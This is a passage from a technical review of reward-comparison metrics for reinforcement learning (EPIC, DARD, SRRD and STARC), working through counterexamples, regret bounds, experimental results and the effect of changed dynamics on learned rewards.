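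The main counterexample has three states in a cycle. Whatever the agent does, it moves from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. Two rewards, R₁ and R₂, are both 0 on these moves. On impossible moves, R₁ is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, while R₂ is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards, so they order policies identically, but their DARD distance is positive. With γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, the distance is 0.998, almost the maximum. DARD is therefore not complete, since a large distance doesn't imply any regret.

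This example depends on Skalse and colleagues' definition of DARD, in which the final comparison draws the current and next states independently, so D contains impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues take D from real data. On the three possible moves, both transformed rewards are 0, so the correlation is undefined rather than wrong.

The objection survives in the robot's world, though, even if D contains only the 13 possible transitions, equally weighted. Let the true reward be 0 for jumps between rooms, which cannot happen anyway, and consider two learned rewards:

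- The first matches the true reward on every possible transition but gives 20 for jumping into A from another room.
- The second is the negative of the true reward on every possible transition. It gives −17.8 for jumping into A from another room, −1.0 for jumping into B and 17.3 for jumping into C.

The table shows each reward for leaving the hall, before and after DARD's transformation with a uniform D_A. Staying in a room has a value of 0 throughout.

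| Move | True reward | Transformed | First learned reward | Transformed | Second learned reward | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to A | 10 | 5.33 | 10 | −6.67 | −10 | 5.33 |
| Hall to B | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 0.33 | −5 | 0.33 |
| Hall to C | 0 | −4.67 | 0 | −4.67 | 0 | −4.67 |

The DARD distance between the first learned reward and the true reward is 0.69, although every policy has the same return under both. The learned reward ranks policy a first, but its transformed version ranks policy a last, so the transformation can change the ordering of policies.

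The second learned reward is worse. Its transformed values equal the true reward's, up to rounding in the jump rewards, so the DARD distance is zero. But it reverses the ordering of policies, and a robot trained on it goes to C and loses all 10 units of achievable return. This is a counterexample, though a contrived one, to Wulfe and colleagues' statement that DARD would correctly identify rewards that differ on possible transitions, given the true dynamics and enough coverage. A trained network would produce exactly these jump rewards only by coincidence, and environments with short steps leave less room for such errors. Still, the example rules out a regret bound like EPIC's for DARD when D contains only possible transitions, because the coverage coefficient K is 13, the distance is 0 and the regret is 10. EPIC cannot fail in this way because its canonical rewards are shaped versions of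 the originals, so a distance of zero over all possible transitions means that the two rewards rank policies alike.

DARD and EPIC tracked regret about equally well in experiments by Skalse and colleagues. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared the metrics over 49,152 pairs of random rewards. The correlation with regret was 0.782 for DARD and 0.778 for EPIC. None of these rewards was learned from data, so this test, too, provides little evidence about learned rewards.

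### SRRD: when most rewards are missing

EPIC and DARD both need a reward function that returns a number, even an unreliable one, for any transition. Sometimes only a list of recorded transitions and their rewards is available. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the term transition sparsity for samples that contain only a minority of the conceivable transitions, because data collection was limited or the environment rules most of them out. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has 40,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make at most 400 of them.

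One sampled version of EPIC adds up the available rewards but divides by the number that full coverage would provide, so every missing reward counts as 0. Suppose the data include a fraction v of the transitions out of s that the formula uses. The average then removes only about a fraction v of the potential Φ(s), and the rest stays in the canonicalized reward, which is supposed to be free of it. The same happens to the potential of s'.

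They illustrate this with eight states, one action and a discount rate of 0.5. The unshaped reward is 1 for every transition, and a random potential between −20 and 20 shapes it. Whatever the potential, the canonical reward for moving from state 1 to state 2 should be 0. Over 1,000 random potentials, its average stayed at about 0, but its standard deviation grew as transitions went missing:

| Transitions missing | Standard deviation of EPIC's canonical reward |
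|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| about 33% | 2.84 |
| about 77% | 7.36 |

Without canonicalisation, the reward would have a standard deviation of about 12.9 if the potentials were uniform over their range. With 77% of transitions missing, EPIC therefore removes less than half of the spread that shaping causes.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) starts from a mixture of the two older formulas. As in DARD, the averages for s and s' use only states that actually follow them. As in EPIC, the last term is an average over the whole sample:

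R(s, a, s') + E[ γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) ]

S₁ stands for states that follow s', S₂ for non-terminal states that follow s, S₃ for all starting states in the sample and S₄ for the states that follow them. This formula alone doesn't remove shaping. It leaves

γ²Φ(S₁) − γΦ(S₂) + γΦ(S₃) − γ²Φ(S₄)

SRRD therefore adds four more terms inside the expectation, one to cancel each of these potentials:

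γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)

S₅ denotes states that follow S₁, and S₆ denotes states that follow S₂. Shaping the first of these terms, for example, adds γ³Φ(S₅) − γ²Φ(S₁), which cancels the leftover γ²Φ(S₁). The new potentials of S₅ and S₆ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they also cancel.

Only the last two added terms include transitions that may not follow the dynamics. Some of these transitions should still be in the data, because S₄ contains S₁ and S₃ contains S₂. If the sample contains every conceivable transition, all the sets are the same and the EPIC, DARD and SRRD formulas become identical. SRRD and DARD take more computation than EPIC, because each transition needs its own averages over pairs of states.

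SRRD also avoids the flaw behind the robot counterexamples. Each of its averages depends on s alone, on s' alone or on neither. If S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, the canonical reward is a shaped version of the original, apart from the small effect of leaving terminal states out of S₂.

### SRRD's guarantees

Nyanhongo and colleagues give upper bounds on the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the rewards, when transitions are missing. Let M be the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, both in absolute value. The bounds are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. They hold when both samples contain the same transitions and every missing transition is one that does not follow the dynamics.

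These bounds are weaker evidence for SRRD than they look. The proof uses the same worst-case limit of 2M on the leftover shaping for all three metrics, then divides it by Z times the number of terms left in each formula. SRRD has the smallest bound because its formula has six terms left, compared with three for DARD and two for EPIC.

The proof contains a better argument for SRRD, but obscures it by setting γ to 1, which makes all three limits 2M. For smaller γ, the limits are (1 + γ)M for EPIC, (γ + γ²)M for DARD and (γ² + γ³)M for SRRD. With γ = 0.7, the value in the paper's main experiments, these are 1.70M, 1.19M and 0.83M. With γ = 0.99 they are 1.99M, 1.97M and 1.95M, so SRRD's worst-case advantage nearly disappears for agents that plan far ahead.

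They also state a regret bound in the same form as EPIC's:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 32K‖R‖₂/(1 − γ) × (SRRD distance between R and R̂)

The constant is 32 instead of 16 because the canonical form has eight terms instead of four. The proof requires K to be finite, S₃ to be distributed like S₄, and S to be distributed like S'. One step also treats S₁, S₂, S₄, S₅ and S₆ as having the same distribution. That is the full-coverage case, in which SRRD is the same as EPIC, so the proof does not establish the bound for the sparse data that SRRD was designed for.

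If the sample leaves out a transition that either optimal policy makes, K is not finite, and a better proof would not help. SRRD's extra terms reduce spurious disagreements between equivalent rewards, but they cannot reveal a disagreement on transitions missing from the data.

### SRRD's experiments

Nyanhongo and colleagues also tested DARD and SRRD in the experiment where EPIC did not reliably identify shaped versions of the same reward. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. As they increased the number of episodes from 1 to 2,000, SRRD approached the correct distance of zero fastest, generally followed by DARD and then EPIC. SRRD also did best when the agent could move only to neighbouring cells.

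Every pair in this experiment was equivalent, so a metric that always returned zero would have scored perfectly. The second experiment is more informative because the metric must also distinguish different rewards. The researchers took rewards associated with different agents, some written by hand and some learned from the agents' behaviour, and classified each by the labels of its nearest neighbours. They did this in seven domains, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records, with four types of reward in each.

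SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations and more accurate than DARD in 24. Most of the gains were small, with a median lead of about 1.8 percentage points over the better of the two, but with one learning method in a drone combat game SRRD reached 78.3% against DARD's 65.1%. SRRD's lead tended to be larger on hand-written rewards, some of which the researchers had deliberately shaped. The researchers did not train policies on the rewards, so neither experiment shows whether SRRD predicts regret.

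SRRD loses its advantage when rewards differ by more than shaping. With random noise of up to five times the largest shaped reward, it did about as badly as EPIC, DARD and a Pearson distance with no canonicalisation. Filling in the missing rewards with a regression model helped SRRD, EPIC and DARD when the reward was a polynomial in the state and action features, but tended to hurt when it was sinusoidal or random. Dividing each sum by the number of rewards present is simpler and generally made all three metrics more accurate, so part of EPIC's trouble with sparse data comes from how the averages are computed. SRRD still kept its lead at low coverage.

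To test how the choice of sampling policy affects SRRD, the researchers compared two shaped samples of one learned reward on a 15-by-15 grid, using four policies to collect the data. The distance should have been zero, but SRRD gave between 0.56 and 0.64, and EPIC and DARD gave between 0.63 and 0.70. The researchers treat 0.58 as the benchmark because SRRD gives that value when the samples include every feasible transition. But 0.58 is much closer to 0.71, the distance between unrelated rewards, than to zero, and collecting more feasible transitions cannot lower it.

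## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

EPIC, DARD and SRRD are designed to be invariant to scaling and shaping, but none is invariant to S'-redistribution, the other kind of change that preserves the ordering of policies. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics are a family of pseudometrics that are invariant to all three. Skalse and colleagues proved that every member of the family bounds worst-case regret from above and below. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and each metric depends on the dynamics τ.

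### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

A STARC distance takes three steps:

1. Canonicalise. Replace each reward R with a standard form c(R) that differs from R only by shaping and S'-redistribution. The map c must be linear, and two rewards must have the same standard form exactly when they differ only in these two ways.
2. Normalise. Divide c(R) by its size, unless it is zero everywhere.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

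The size can be any norm, such as L1 (the sum of absolute values), L2 or L∞ (the largest absolute value). The final distance can also come from any norm, or from a measure that stays within constant factors of a norm's distance, such as an angle. EPIC has the same structure, but its first step removes only shaping.

The first step discards most of a reward function. For the robot in the hall, a reward is a list of 48 numbers, one for each triple (s, a, s'), so the space of rewards has 48 dimensions. S'-redistribution accounts for 36 of them and shaping for four, and the remaining eight affect the ordering of policies.

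The easiest canonicalisation to compute is Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL):

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[ R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') ], with S' drawn from τ(s, a)

V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards under a fixed policy that is the same for every reward function. Averaging over S' removes S'-redistribution, and the two V terms apply potential shaping with V as the potential. If R was already shaped with a potential Φ, V(s) is lower by Φ(s) in every state, so the V terms cancel the earlier shaping.

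Another option is the minimal L2 projection, which picks the unique reward with the smallest L2 norm among those that differ from R by shaping and S'-redistribution. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses this projection with L2 for the other two steps, and halves the result so that it runs from 0 to 1. The paper describes almost all pairs of rewards as about 0.5 apart because most are nearly orthogonal, but its formula gives 0.71 for orthogonal rewards. The distances below are also halved unless stated otherwise.

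### The robot's rewards by hand

This example applies VAL with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random. The expected true reward is 10 for action a, 4 for b and 0 for c, and the rooms give no further reward, so V is 14/3 ≈ 4.67 in the hall and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting 4.67 from each expected reward gives 5.33, −0.67 and −4.67.

The shaped reward from the same example is 16 for entering room C and −2 for every later step there. Room C therefore has a value of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and the hall has a value of 2.67. The canonical reward for action c is 16 − 2.67 + 0.9 × (−20) = −4.67, the same as before.

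| Reward function | Action a | Action b | Action c | STARC distance from R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R (true reward) | 5.33 | −0.67 | −4.67 | 0 |
| 100R | 533 | −67 | −467 | 0 |
| R with shaping | 5.33 | −0.67 | −4.67 | 0 |
| R with S'-redistribution | 5.33 | −0.67 | −4.67 | 0 |
| Learned reward, B and C swapped | 4.67 | −4.33 | −0.33 | 0.42 |

For the last row, the L2 norms of the two triples are 7.12 and 6.38. Dividing each triple by its norm gives (0.75, −0.09, −0.66) for the true reward and (0.73, −0.68, −0.05) for the learned one. These are 0.84 apart, or 0.42 after halving. Under plain L2 distance, this reward was the closest to R.

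VAL also handles the two rewards for which DARD gave misleading distances. Its average over S' excludes rewards for impossible transitions, so the reward that differs from R only on those transitions has distance 0 from R, and the one that reverses R on every possible transition has distance 1.

### Soundness and completeness

A pseudometric d is sound if there is a positive constant U such that, for all rewards R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁),

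J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the returns under R₁ and R₂, and max J₁ − min J₁ is the range of achievable true return. If an agent switches to a policy whose return under R₂ is at least as high, the true return it loses, as a fraction of this range, is at most U times the distance.

A pseudometric is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) satisfies

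J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂)

A large distance then guarantees that some policy change would cause high regret under the true reward without lowering expected return under the learned one. The definition also requires two rewards to have distance zero if all policies have the same expected return under each of them.

Both definitions concern the worst pair of policies, and an agent may never move from one policy in that pair to the other. A robot that fully optimises the reward that swaps B and C goes to A and loses nothing. But a robot that takes action a with probability 4/9 and action b with probability 5/9 has a true return of 6.67 and a learned return of 5. If it switches to action c, its learned return stays at 5 and its true return falls to 0, so the worst-case regret is 0.67 of the range. Training that stops early or gets stuck can end at such a policy.

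The next table compares four learned rewards. Each gives 0 for entering C, except where it says otherwise.

| Learned reward | Loss after full optimisation | Worst-case regret | VAL, random policy | VAL, always action c | Minimal projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for A, 7 for B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 10 for A, 0 for B, 5 for C | 0 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 for A, 12.5 for B | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
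| −R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Rewards as directions

These bounds are easiest to understand geometrically. A policy's return is the inner product of its occupancy measure and the reward. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. If we ignore what the robot does inside a room, its polytope is a triangle with corners a, b and c.

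A reward defines a direction in this polytope along which the return increases. Moving at right angles to that direction leaves the return unchanged. Shaping and S'-redistribution alter only the components of the reward perpendicular to the subspace the polytope lies in, so they do not change the direction within it. Scaling by a positive constant changes the reward's length but not its direction.

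Two rewards are therefore two arrows with an angle θ between them. If a policy moves a distance t at right angles to the second arrow, the second return stays the same and the first changes by t × sin θ times the length of the first arrow. When θ is small, such a move can lose only a small share of the first return's range, but when θ is large, the polytope has room for a move that loses a large share.

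Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use this angle itself as the distance between rewards. The angle is a STARC metric, and according to Skalse and colleagues, every other STARC metric is within constant factors of it.

Loss after full optimisation changes much less smoothly with the angle. A linear function over a polytope has its maximum at a corner, and turning the arrow slightly usually leaves the maximum at the same corner. Past some threshold, the maximum jumps to a different corner. In the table, the loss is zero for the first two rewards and 0.60 for the third.

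### Why both bounds hold

The proof of soundness uses the fact that all norms on a finite list of numbers agree up to constant factors. So if the STARC distance is d, the two standardised rewards differ by at most a constant times d on any transition. As in the proof of EPIC's regret bound, the regret is then at most a constant times d.

This bound is in standardised units, and undoing the normalisation multiplies it by the size of c(R₁). The key step is to replace that size with the range of achievable return, which works because the range is also a norm on canonical rewards. A reward with zero range gives every policy the same return, and once shaping and S'-redistribution are removed, the only such reward is zero everywhere. Each measure of size is therefore at most a constant multiple of the other.

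To prove completeness, Skalse and colleagues first show that the angle θ between the two arrows is at least a constant times d. The polytope contains a ball of its own dimension with some fixed diameter. One diameter of this ball is parallel to the plane of the two arrows and at right angles to the second arrow. The policies at its two ends have equal returns under R₂, but their returns under R₁ differ by the diameter's length times the first arrow's length times sin θ.

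Both arguments prove that constants exist, but not how large they are. In the robot's world, the ratio of worst-case regret to the VAL distance in the table runs from 1.0 to 1.7, so the distance tracks worst-case regret closely there, but it may not in a large environment.

In a problem with one state, no discounting and 10,001 actions, the true reward might be 1 for 5,000 of the actions and 0 for the rest. If the learned reward differs only in giving 2 for one of the zero-reward actions, an agent that optimises it takes that action and earns no true reward, yet the STARC distance with VAL, a random policy and L2 norms is 0.02. As in the three-action example, the distance gives little weight to the action whose reward is wrong, here because it weights many actions uniformly rather than because a coverage distribution rarely includes b. Soundness still holds, but U must be at least 50. The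 constants also depend on any weights in the norm.

### What uniqueness means

Skalse and colleagues also proved that any two pseudometrics that are both sound and complete are bilipschitz equivalent. That is, there are positive constants ℓ and u such that, for all pairs of rewards,

ℓ × d₁(R₁, R₂) ≤ d₂(R₁, R₂) ≤ u × d₁(R₁, R₂)

The worst-case regret is at least a positive constant times d₁, because d₁ is complete, and at most a constant times d₂, because d₂ is sound. So d₁ is at most a constant times d₂, and swapping d₁ and d₂ gives the reverse bound.

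All such metrics therefore give distance zero to the same pairs of rewards, those that order policies the same way. If a sequence of learned rewards converges to the true reward under one of these metrics, it converges under all of them. No sound and complete metric improves on STARC by more than a constant factor, and Skalse and colleagues call their work "essentially a complete answer" to how to measure the distance between rewards.

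Constant factors can matter a great deal, though. In the example with 10,001 actions, replacing L2 with L∞ in both steps changes the distance from 0.02 to 1.00, the largest possible value. Both versions are STARC metrics, but a researcher using the L2 version would be reassured about a reward that leads to total loss.

Equivalent metrics can also rank learned rewards differently. In the table above, VAL with a random policy puts the reward with B and C swapped closer to R than the one that gives 12.5 for entering B (0.42 against 0.60). VAL with a policy that always takes action c reverses this order (0.50 against 0.39), even though the second reward is worse on both measures of regret. The theorem gives no basis for choosing between these metrics, and Skalse and colleagues leave open which works best in practice. The theorem also does not rule out better metrics for a weaker kind of regret,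 such as the loss after full optimisation.

### How EPIC can bound regret without being sound

Gleave and colleagues' Theorem 4.9 bounds regret by the EPIC distance times the L2 size of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues extended this bound to all pairs of policies that meet the condition in the definition of soundness, with one constant that holds for every τ. They also proved that EPIC is not sound, which is compatible with the bound because a reward's L2 size can be large while the range of achievable return is tiny.

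For example, suppose an agent either presses a button or waits at each step, and a fair coin toss then determines whether the next room is red or blue, regardless of the action. A fair coin toss also determines the first room. The true reward is 1 for pressing and −1 for waiting, plus x if the next room is red and minus x if it is blue. The learned reward has the same room terms but gives −1 for pressing and 1 for waiting.

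The coin's payments average zero, so they do not affect the ordering of policies. With γ = 0.9, true returns range from −10 to 10. An agent trained on the learned reward always waits, so its true return is −10 and its regret is 20, the largest possible.

Now let D give equal probability to all eight transitions, which is what a random policy would produce. The average reward for leaving each room is zero, so EPIC's canonicalisation changes nothing. The correlation between the two rewards is (x² − 1)/(x² + 1), and the EPIC distance is 1/√(x² + 1).

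| Coin payment x | EPIC distance | L2 size of true reward | Bound from Theorem 4.9 | Actual regret | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 320 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 320 | 20 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 10.05 | 320 | 20 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100.0 | 320 | 20 | 1 |

As the EPIC distance goes to zero, the L2 norm grows so that their product stays at 1, and the bound never improves. Because the relative regret is always 1 while the distance goes to zero, no constant U can satisfy the definition of soundness. Poor coverage doesn't cause this failure, since every transition is possible, D is uniform over them, and the coverage coefficient is only 2.

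The general proof likewise starts from two small rewards that order policies in opposite ways and adds the same large S'-redistribution to both. This construction works in any environment and against any metric that canonicalises for shaping alone.

### Equivalent rewards that EPIC separates

EPIC is also not complete. In the coin game, we can keep the payments for pressing and waiting but reverse those for the coin, so that blue pays x and red costs x. The ordering of policies doesn't change, but for x = 100 the EPIC distance from the original reward is above 0.9999. Skalse and Abate show that, starting from any reward, S'-redistribution alone can produce two rewards whose EPIC distance is arbitrarily close to 1.

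There is a good argument for EPIC here. If the agent could choose its room, opposite behaviour would be optimal under these two rewards, and EPIC leaves τ out of the calculation so that it can detect such differences.

The defence fails for a pair of rewards that Skalse and colleagues describe. Both are zero except when the agent takes action u in state s₁. The first reward is then 1 if u leads back to s₁ and some small positive value, say 0.1, if it leads to s₂. The second is 0.1 for returning to s₁ and 1 for reaching s₂. Whatever the dynamics, each reward's return is a non-negative constant times the discounted frequency with which the policy takes u in s₁. The two constants are either both positive or both zero, so the rewards rank policies the same way in every environment.

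With two states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and uniform distributions, their EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for unrelated rewards. EPIC can remove only one fixed scaling and shaping, and these rewards do not differ in that way. In each environment they differ by S'-redistribution and a scale factor that depends on τ. This is consistent with the earlier theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that a change other than shaping alters the optimal policies for some reward and some dynamics, not for every reward.

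A large EPIC distance is therefore weak evidence that a reward is bad. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the rewards that language models wrote for simulated robots stayed at an EPIC distance of 0.3 to 0.45 from the reference reward. Repeated revision improved the trained policies without bringing the rewards closer. EPIC's incompleteness could be part of the reason, but the same policy can also do well under rewards that rank policies differently.

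### Which normalisation of regret matters

Skalse and colleagues argue that a loss means little unless it is compared with the range of achievable returns. A loss of ε is serious if that range is only slightly larger than ε, even if the reward's L2 size is large. The L2 size also counts rewards that affect no policy's return. In the robot's world, a reward of one million for the impossible arrival in room C after action a raises the L2 size under uniform coverage to about 144,000 but leaves the range of returns at 10.

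There are also reasons to prefer a bound relative to the reward's L2 size. If the coin game's rewards are dollars, a player who wins or loses $100 on every toss may not care much about losing $2 per step by waiting. A bound on relative regret requires the same accuracy however little is at stake. The range also depends on τ, so a bound relative to it applies to only one environment at a time, whereas the bound relative to L2 size requires no knowledge of the dynamics beyond the reward itself.

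Skalse and Abate found another problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. They prove that, in the usual models of a noisily rational agent, two reward functions can produce almost identical policies while their STARC distance is close to 1, because behaviour varies continuously with the reward function. For example, εR and −εR are both so weak when ε is small that the agent acts almost at random. Giving every reward function the same L2 norm does not solve the problem, because rewards like those for the coin can make up the required norm.

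The range seems the better choice for deciding whether a learned reward is safe to optimise in a known environment. Someone who cares about absolute losses can reasonably object to it, but using L2 size doesn't resolve that objection, because irrelevant rewards can inflate it without limit. Stating the largest acceptable loss in the reward's own units would be more direct.

### Tests in random environments

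The experiment in which EPIC and DARD tracked regret about equally well was part of a larger comparison. In the same random environments, Skalse and colleagues tested 223 pseudometrics with different combinations of canonicalisation, normalisation and final distance. Each action could typically lead to about five of the 32 states. Two random rewards are almost always nearly orthogonal, so they drew pairs of random rewards and moved from one to the other in 16 steps. This produced the 49,152 pairs across 192 environments.

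The table gives each metric's correlation with regret when the metric uses the same norm to normalise rewards and to measure the distance between them. The weighted norms weight each transition by its probability under τ. "VAL without averaging" keeps the value terms but omits the average over next states, so it removes shaping but not S'-redistribution.

| Canonicalisation | L2 | Weighted L2 | L1 | Weighted L1 |
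|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.598 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.823 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.835 |
| VAL without averaging | 0.782 | 0.845 | 0.800 | 0.867 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

STARC is ahead in every column, and VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. But with L2 norms, the lead over EPIC falls from 0.078 to 0.033 when the norms exclude impossible transitions. More than half of that lead therefore seems to come from excluding those transitions, which EPIC can also do if τ is available. VAL without averaging, with L1 for normalising and weighted L1 for measuring, had the highest correlation (0.876), but that combination is not a STARC metric.

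A linear fit to the EPIC distance accounts for about 61% of the variance in regret, compared with 76% for STARC with L1. With weighted L1 norms, EPIC reaches 69%. Nyanhongo and colleagues call STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal, but the difference between 61% and 76% is more than marginal. They also object, fairly, that VAL needs a value function, which takes much more computation than their sample averages.

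These correlations do not test the theorems directly. The experiment measured the loss between optimal policies, averaged over the two directions of comparison, while soundness and completeness concern the worst pair of policies. It did not test coverage either. EPIC and DARD used uniform distributions over states and actions, and every metric had exact reward values for every triple, so no error could fall on an uncovered transition. The random rewards also differed slightly on almost every transition, which probably favoured norms that average over transitions. VAL with L∞ for both steps, which detected the single bad action among 10,001, had a correlation of only 0.756.

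### Estimating STARC in Reacher

Exact computation is feasible only in small environments. For Reacher, Skalse and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate the value function of a random policy. They then sampled states and actions uniformly and took the next states from the simulator. The table shows the estimated L2 distances from the true reward, which range from 0 to 2 because the researchers did not halve them.

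| Reward | Estimated distance | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with shaping | 0.90 | 0 |
| True reward plus a weaker second target | 1.26 | small |
| Random reward | 1.38 | about 1.41 |
| Negative of true reward | 1.71 | 2 |

The order is right, but the first row is far too high, because shaping should leave the distance at zero. Skalse and colleagues attribute the error to noise, which can only add to a sum of absolute values, and they consider it a minor problem for ranking rewards. It matters more when deciding whether a single learned reward is good enough. On the same scale, the robot's reward with B and C swapped has an exact distance of 0.84 and a worst-case regret of two thirds of the range, so an estimate of 0.90 could come from either a harmless reward or a dangerous one.

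Their appendix also describes a reward that equals the true one on possible transitions and is random on impossible ones. Including it in the published table of distances would have tested whether the estimate ignores S'-redistribution, but the table omits it.

Estimating the distance from samples also reintroduces a coverage distribution D. Sampling states and actions uniformly is one choice of D, and a learned reward's errors on rarely sampled transitions will barely affect the estimate. The exact metric avoids sampling error but requires the values of both rewards on every possible transition, and in most applications the true reward's values are available only for transitions in the data.

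### Another metric called STARC

*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou et al., 2025) uses the name STARC for a different measure, "Scale and Translation Adjusted Reward Correlation", which compares learned and reference toxicity scores on a sample of language model outputs. The paper defines it in two ways. In the main text, it is the L1 distance between the two lists of scores after subtracting the mean from each list and then dividing each by its L1 norm. In the appendix, it is the mean squared error that remains after rescaling and shifting the reference scores to fit the learned ones as closely as possible.

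The appendix version is not a STARC metric in the original sense, because dividing every learned score by 10 divides the error by 100 but leaves the ordering of outputs unchanged. The main-text version removes scale, but it compares scores only on the sampled outputs, and a language model that trains on the learned reward can produce others. The soundness and completeness theorems apply to neither version, so the values Patel and colleagues report, between 0.63 and 0.85 in their main comparison, do not bound regret.

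## What happens when the environment's dynamics change

STARC's soundness and completeness theorems do not include a coverage distribution, but coverage still affects the result through the norm, the fixed policy in VAL and, most importantly, the transition dynamics τ. Two rewards at distance zero under one τ can be opposites under another.

### Where coverage enters STARC

STARC allows weighted norms, which count some transitions more than others. In the earlier example with one state, three actions and no discounting, the true reward is 1 for a and 0 for b and c, and the learned reward differs only in giving 2 for b. If VAL's fixed policy chooses actions at their frequencies in D, VAL subtracts each reward's mean over D. If the norm is also the root mean square over D, the STARC distance equals the EPIC distance. Both are 0.063 when D gives b a probability δ of 0.001.

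This is a valid STARC metric because every action has a positive weight, so the soundness theorem applies. An agent that optimises the learned reward still loses the whole range of achievable return, so the constant U must be at least 1/0.063, or about 16. With δ = 0.0001, U must be at least 50.

The growth comes from a step in the soundness proof that bounds the largest difference between the standardised rewards by their weighted distance. If the smallest weight on any transition is m, a difference of e on that transition adds only me² to the mean square, so the largest difference can be 1/√m times the weighted distance. In the example, the distance shrinks like 2√δ while this factor grows like 1/√δ. The resulting bound on regret stays near 4 however small δ is, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

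If neither the norm nor VAL's policy gives b any weight, a reward that is non-zero only for b has size zero. The weighted norm is then no longer a norm on canonical rewards, so the theorem does not apply. The distance between the true and learned rewards is 0 even though the loss is total.

Some zero weights are harmless, because Skalse and colleagues require a norm only on canonical rewards. For a given state and action, VAL assigns the same value to every next state, so a norm can ignore impossible transitions without losing information. VAL also makes the canonical rewards in each state average to zero under its fixed policy, so the value for one action can be calculated from the values for the others. If that policy chooses uniformly among the three actions and the norm ignores b, the distance is still 0.53, because the learned reward for b changes the average that VAL subtracts from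 a and c. If the norm ignored two actions, errors of +2 and −2 on them would cancel in that average, and the distance would be zero.

For one of their sample-based estimators of STARC distances, which applies the Pearson distance to canonical rewards, Skalse and colleagues also require D to give every transition a positive probability. Even then, a finite sample gives zero weight to any transition it omits. With δ = 0.001, a sample of 1,000 actions has a 37% chance of omitting b. If it does, and the data used to estimate VAL's value function also omit b, the estimated distance is zero.

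### An action that leads somewhere new

Suppose an agent starts in state s and chooses between two actions. In training, action a leads to state x for a reward of 1, and action b leads to state y for a reward of 0. In deployment, a leads to state z instead. The true reward for that transition is −10, but the learned reward is +10. The two reward functions agree everywhere else, and once the agent enters x, y or z, it stays there and receives no further reward.

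The table shows the expected rewards and the canonical rewards, using VAL with a policy that chooses uniformly.

| Dynamics | Reward function | Expected reward, a | Expected reward, b | Canonical, a | Canonical, b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | True | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Training | Learned | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Deployment | True | −10 | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| Deployment | Learned | 10 | 0 | 5 | −5 |

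The STARC distance is 0 under the training dynamics and 1, the maximum, under the deployment dynamics. An agent that optimises the learned reward takes action a in both environments. In training it earns 1, the best possible return, and in deployment it earns −10, the worst. (The theorems assume that the agent can reach every state. A few training episodes that start in z would satisfy this condition without changing either distance.)

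The training dynamics therefore act like a coverage distribution that omits the transition from s to z. Changing the norm's weights cannot fix this, because VAL averages over next states before the norm is applied, and the reward for z has no weight in that average.

EPIC's distributions determine whether the rewards for z enter the calculation, even though its formula does not contain τ. The next table uses a discount rate of 0.9, uniform actions and independent draws of the state, action and next state. The other three states share the remaining probability equally, and all rewards not listed above are 0.

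| Probability of z in D_S | EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.00001 | 0.06 |
| 0.001 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 (uniform) | 0.995 |

D_S usually comes from training data, which would put this example at or near the top of the table. A broad D_S gives a clear warning, but the researcher has to know that z exists and know the true reward for reaching it. DARD, which assumes that the dynamics stay the same, also gives a distance of 0 if both its data and its transition model come from training.

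### What behaviour in training cannot reveal

The learned reward for z was arbitrary in this example. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the same freedom exists whenever the dynamics change. Take any reward function R, any two sets of dynamics, and any table of target values, one for each state and action. Another reward function exists that

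- has the same expected reward as R for every state and action in training, and
- has the target value as its expected reward in deployment, for every state and action whose dynamics have changed.

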